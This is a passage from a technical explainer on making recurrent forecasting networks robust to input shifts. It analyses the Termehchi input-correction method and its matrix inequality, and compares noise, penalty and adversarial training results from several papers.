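A norm bound for the network alone misses the effect of feedback. Suppose its gain is 2, and the environment turns each change in the network's output into a change in later inputs with a gain of 0.4. If the outside disturbance has energy norm α, the output deviation satisfies

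‖deviation‖ ≤ 2 (α + 0.4 ‖deviation‖)

Solving for the deviation gives a limit of 10α, five times the limit without feedback. If the environment's gain is 0.5 or more, this argument gives no limit. A closed-loop test measures the combined effect even if the environment's gain is unknown, but only for the situations the tester simulates.

Tumma and colleagues also give a reason why the largest gain isn't the only number that matters. A random disturbance of the state rarely points in the most sensitive direction, so its effect depends on how many directions the recurrent weights amplify. Two networks can have the same worst case even if one is sensitive in a single direction and the other in a hundred. The second will usually do worse under random noise, but a norm bound doesn't capture this difference.

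### Thresholds between tests

A certificate can rule out failures that lie just beyond the tested range. Take the network with two resting states from the section on the linear model's validity:

h_t = tanh(1.5 h_{t-1} + 0.5 x_t)

With zero input, the network's state rests at 0.86. Suppose a tester tries constant input offsets of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The state stays positive each time, and the largest offset moves it by 0.21. An offset of −0.45, which is an eighth larger, pushes the network over a threshold. The state then settles at −0.92, a deviation of 1.78, more than eight times the deviation at −0.4.

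The four smaller tests give no sign of a jump this large. A gradient search limited to disturbances of 0.4 can't find it, and the local linear model doesn't predict it. However, the certificate program for sequences of every length has no solution for this network, which is a warning.

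## Can the norm be used to make a trained network less sensitive?

In the linear model it can, and without retraining. Termehchi and colleagues add a correction to each input, which they compute from the network's own previous state. The corrected network receives

x_t + d_t + V ŝ_{t-1}

where ŝ is the state under shifted inputs and V is a fixed matrix of weights. The electricity forecaster has one input, so V is a single row and the correction is one number added to each meter reading. The LSTM's own weights don't change.

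The method assumes that the shift does not change the correct outputs (β = 0), as when a faulty meter changes the readings but not the building's actual electricity use. If the building does use more electricity, the correction also damps the network's response to that real increase.

### What the correction does to the state

With the correction, the linear model becomes

ŝ_t = A ŝ_{t-1} + B (x_t + d_t + V ŝ_{t-1})

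Subtracting the original, uncorrected run and writing ŝ as s + δ gives

δ_t = (A + BV) δ_{t-1} + B V s_{t-1} + B d_t

The matrix A + BV has replaced A, so a suitable V makes deviations fade faster. But the term B V s_{t-1} doesn't contain the disturbance, so the corrected state and forecasts differ from the original ones even when there is no shift.

This side effect is hard to avoid because x and d enter through the same matrix B. The corrected model responds to an ordinary input exactly as it does to a disturbance, so reducing its sensitivity to disturbances also reduces its sensitivity to ordinary inputs.

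In the leaky memory with A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, setting V = −1 makes the memory keep 0.8 of its state per step instead of 0.9, which reduces its gain from 1 to 0.5. If the input is a steady 1 and a faulty sensor adds 0.1, the state should settle at 1 but settles at 1.1 without the correction and 0.55 with it. The correction reduces the sensor's contribution from 0.1 to 0.05, but it also lowers the state's response to the true input from 1 to 0.5, which introduces an error of 0.5.

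Applying V to the difference between the current state and its average in the recordings would partly fix this. The unwanted term would then be zero whenever the original state is at its average, but the correction would still damp ordinary variation around that average.

### The aim and the inequality

Termehchi and colleagues try to limit both effects together by looking for the V that minimizes the H-infinity norm from the pair (d_t, s_{t-1}) to the deviation δ_t while keeping the corrected model stable.

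The bounded real lemma turns a limit γ on this norm into a matrix inequality, but the inequality contains products of the unknowns V and P. The standard remedy is to work with R = P⁻¹ and K = VR instead. Then (A + BV)R equals AR + BK, which is linear in R and K.

That doesn't help with the ordinary state, which enters through BV, because V = KR⁻¹ isn't linear in K and R. To keep the problem convex, Termehchi and colleagues treat the whole product V s_{t-1} as an outside signal that enters through B. With the transpose and block sizes that the lemma requires, the program minimizes γ subject to R being positive definite and

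[ R, (AR + BK)ᵀ, R, 0;
 AR + BK, R, 0, [B B];
 R, 0, I, 0;
 0, [B B]ᵀ, 0, γ²I ]

being positive definite as well. Afterwards V = KR⁻¹.

The change of variables defeats the purpose of including the ordinary state. V now appears only in A + BV, and the program does not penalize its size. Repeating B multiplies the norm by √2 whatever V is, so the program gives the same V as it would without the ordinary state. The guarantee for the ordinary state is γ times the norm of V, as Termehchi and colleagues state, and nothing in the program keeps this product small.

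The leaky memory shows how much this matters:

| V | Fraction kept per step | Gain from the shift | Norm in the original aim | Norm in the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| −9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

V = −1 best serves the original aim, but the inequality leads to V = −9, which erases the memory completely. A network without memory is insensitive to past sensor errors, but it would be a poor forecaster.

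Even V = −1 improves the total bound only for very large shifts. With a steady input of 1 over 96 steps, the original state has an energy norm of about 9.1. The total bound on the deviation is 0.5α + 0.5 × 9.1, compared with α for the uncorrected model. The corrected bound is lower only if α exceeds 9.1, which means a shift nearly as large as the input. This threshold is the same for every V between −9 and 0.

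An LSTM has many state values, and there may be a V that does little harm on ordinary data. Finding it would require either limiting V in the program or searching over several values of V while also checking the forecasts on unshifted data.

### From 512 states to 50

With 512 state values the program is large, so Termehchi and colleagues reduce the model before solving for V. They use the controllability Gramian, the matrix from the section on the H-infinity norm that measures how strongly inputs can move the state in each direction. They project the state onto its 50 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and solve the program for 50 weights instead of 512. This reduces the number of separate entries in R from 131,328 to 1,275. In operation, the software projects the LSTM's full state onto the same 50 directions at every step and computes the correction from the result.

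The argument for this step is that a correction at the input can't do much about a direction that inputs barely move. But the Gramian doesn't account for the readout. It measures squared size, so if inputs move one direction a hundredth as far as another, that direction scores a ten-thousandth as high. It still matters just as much to the forecast if the readout gives it a hundred times the weight.

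Balanced truncation, a classical method, avoids this by also using an observability Gramian. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) describes this Gramian as a measure of how much each state contributes to the outputs over time. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) applies the same principle to network compression by keeping a hidden direction only if inputs reach it and the output depends on it.

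The reduction also weakens the guarantee, because the inequality now covers only the 50-state model. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) gives a reduction that provably keeps the robustness certificate for recurrent equilibrium networks, which have a built-in gain limit. Termehchi and colleagues have no such proof, but they could put the finished V back into the 512-state model and recompute its eigenvalues and norm, which takes little work.

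### What the experiment found

Termehchi and colleagues tested the correction on the electricity forecaster with two of their simulated shifts, running ten trials of each. Compared with the same LSTM without the correction, the mean squared error fell by an average of 75% under fixed-magnitude shifts and 59% under uniform ones, which corresponds to drops of roughly 50% and 36% in root mean square error.

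These improvements are large, and they already account for any harm the term B V s_{t-1} did during the shifted tests. They also come from the real LSTM, which matters because a correction designed on a linear model can fail on the actual system, as Abuduweili and Liu found with their balancing poles.

The main missing result is the error on unshifted data. As an invented example, suppose the uncorrected network has a mean squared error of 1 on ordinary inputs and 10 under a shift. A 75% reduction would bring the error under a shift down to 2.5. But if the correction also raised the ordinary error from 1 to 2, and shifts occurred a tenth of the time, the overall error would rise from 1.9 to 2.05. Termehchi and colleagues plan to add a stage that detects shifts, which would help if the correction ran only when a shift was detected.

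The choice of shifts also favours the method. Both add errors that are independent from hour to hour, and almost any smoothing reduces such errors. A moving average over three readings would cut their mean squared size by 67%, though it would also blur the real load. A constant meter offset would be a harder test because averaging would leave it unchanged. The experiment doesn't compare the method with a moving average or with a network trained on noisy or adversarial inputs.

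All the data come from one building and one year, and every shift is simulated. V also depends on the test data through A and B, but not on the right answers, so any advantage from this is probably small.

### Training with noise

An operator who can retrain the network has other options. The simplest is to add random noise to the training inputs and leave the targets unchanged.

Suppose the right answer equals the input, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecast is w times the input. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches the input, the mean squared error is

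(1 − w)² + 0.25 w²

The second term is the noise variance times the squared gain, so training with noise penalizes the gain. At the best w, 0.8, the error under noise falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but the error on clean inputs rises from 0 to 0.04. The network responds less to everything, as it does with the correction V. However, the training loss includes the error on clean inputs, so minimizing it balances that error against the smaller effect of noise, whereas the matrix inequality doesn't include that error.

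For a network with many inputs, small independent noise penalizes the sum of squared sensitivities. This sum measures the average case, so it can stay low even if one pattern of errors is very damaging.

*Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) adds noise while training Mamba, a recent recurrent design, to predict physical systems from its own earlier predictions. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0005 on normalized inputs. It starts after 10% of the training steps and stops for the final 20% so that the network can refine its fit on clean data.

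Another option is to add the noise to the hidden state. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) reports better robustness to input perturbations with no loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but notes that the stabilizing effect could reduce the network's capacity for long-term memory.

### Training with a penalty

A penalty can target the effect of noise directly. Amini, Liu and Motee (2021), in *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise*, estimate how input noise with covariance Σ spreads through the state:

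P_t = F_s P_{t-1} F_sᵀ + F_x Σ F_xᵀ

Here P_t is the estimated covariance of the state, and F_s and F_x are the derivatives of the network's update with respect to the old state and the input. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the resulting output variance. This is also a linear approximation, but the program recomputes it at every step around the network's actual state, so it approximates the network more closely than a single A and B can.

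They compared this with a penalty on a cruder upper bound, built from the norms of the weight matrices, and with forcing the recurrent matrix to have a norm of at most 1. The task was to recognize handwritten digits row by row, with a plain recurrent network of 60 hidden values:

| Training | Noise level that causes 5% errors | 10% errors | Norm of the recurrent matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced stability | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
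| Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.96 |
| Penalty on the upper bound | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Penalty on the estimated variance | 1.47 | 1.83 | 2.96 |

The variance penalty roughly tripled the noise the network could tolerate, and both penalized networks came close to the ordinary network's accuracy on clean digits. Forced stability did worst. It limits only the recurrent weights, not the input weights, and it also lowered clean accuracy, so that network started nearer to the error thresholds. The most noise-tolerant network has a recurrent norm of almost 3, so this norm alone can't certify it against a worst-case disturbance.

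Stability doesn't always cost accuracy. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, modelled an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around bottles. They penalized an LSTM layer whenever it came close to violating

largest forget gate + largest input gate × norm of the candidate's recurrent weights < 1

The penalized LSTM predicted the oven's temperatures better than one trained without the penalty. Past heating affects an oven less and less over time, so a model in which past inputs must also lose their effect suits it well. But the test used a single run of the oven, and the unpenalized network used settings that De Carli and colleagues had tuned for the penalized one. The condition guarantees only that the state stays bounded, not that the effect of an input shift fades.

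Hamelbeck and Schiffer penalize the recurrent norm heavily above 1 and hardly at all below it, to avoid losing accuracy once the network is stable. *Deep Regularized RNNs for Virtual Analog Modeling* (2025) imposes hard limits on LSTMs that imitate analogue audio equipment, because the models crackled when someone turned the controls. A looser limit on one set of weights removed the formal guarantee, but it still reduced the crackling significantly and made slightly better use of the network's capacity.

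### The price in accuracy

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging inputs that a search can find. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* first trains a forecaster on clean data, then attacks it and continues training on the attacked inputs with clean targets. On hourly electricity data, the mean absolute error on clean inputs fell from 48.2 to 46.4 kilowatts. Results on three other datasets were mixed:

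| Data | Clean error, before → after | Error added by the attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.057 → 0.053 |
| River flow | 10.6 → 7.4 | 1.4 → 2.8 |
| US births | 379 → 366 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

For river flow, the attack added nearly twice as much error as before, but the clean error fell by more than the added error rose. The total error under attack therefore fell from 12.1 to 10.1, but this drop does not show that the network became more robust. The attacks stop when a detector raises an alarm, so their size may also have changed. The paper attributes the better clean accuracy to less overfitting, but some of it may come from the extra training, since the comparison includes no network given the same extra training on clean data. Road traffic shows the usual trade-off, with about 6% more clean error and 8% less added error.

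*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* also finds that the effect of adversarial training depends on the data. It reduced the damage from sensor faults on two single-target datasets, but increased it on road traffic in all three runs. Training on simulated faults consistently helped on road traffic.

How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often shifts occur. In *FUSION* (2025), an LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.119 on clean synthetic data and 0.983 when the inputs had gaps, noise and short shocks. A smaller recurrent model had errors of 0.459 on the clean data and 0.762 on the corrupted data. The LSTM has the lower average error unless more than about 61% of the inputs are corrupted. An operator who cares mainly about performance on corrupted inputs might still choose the smaller model.
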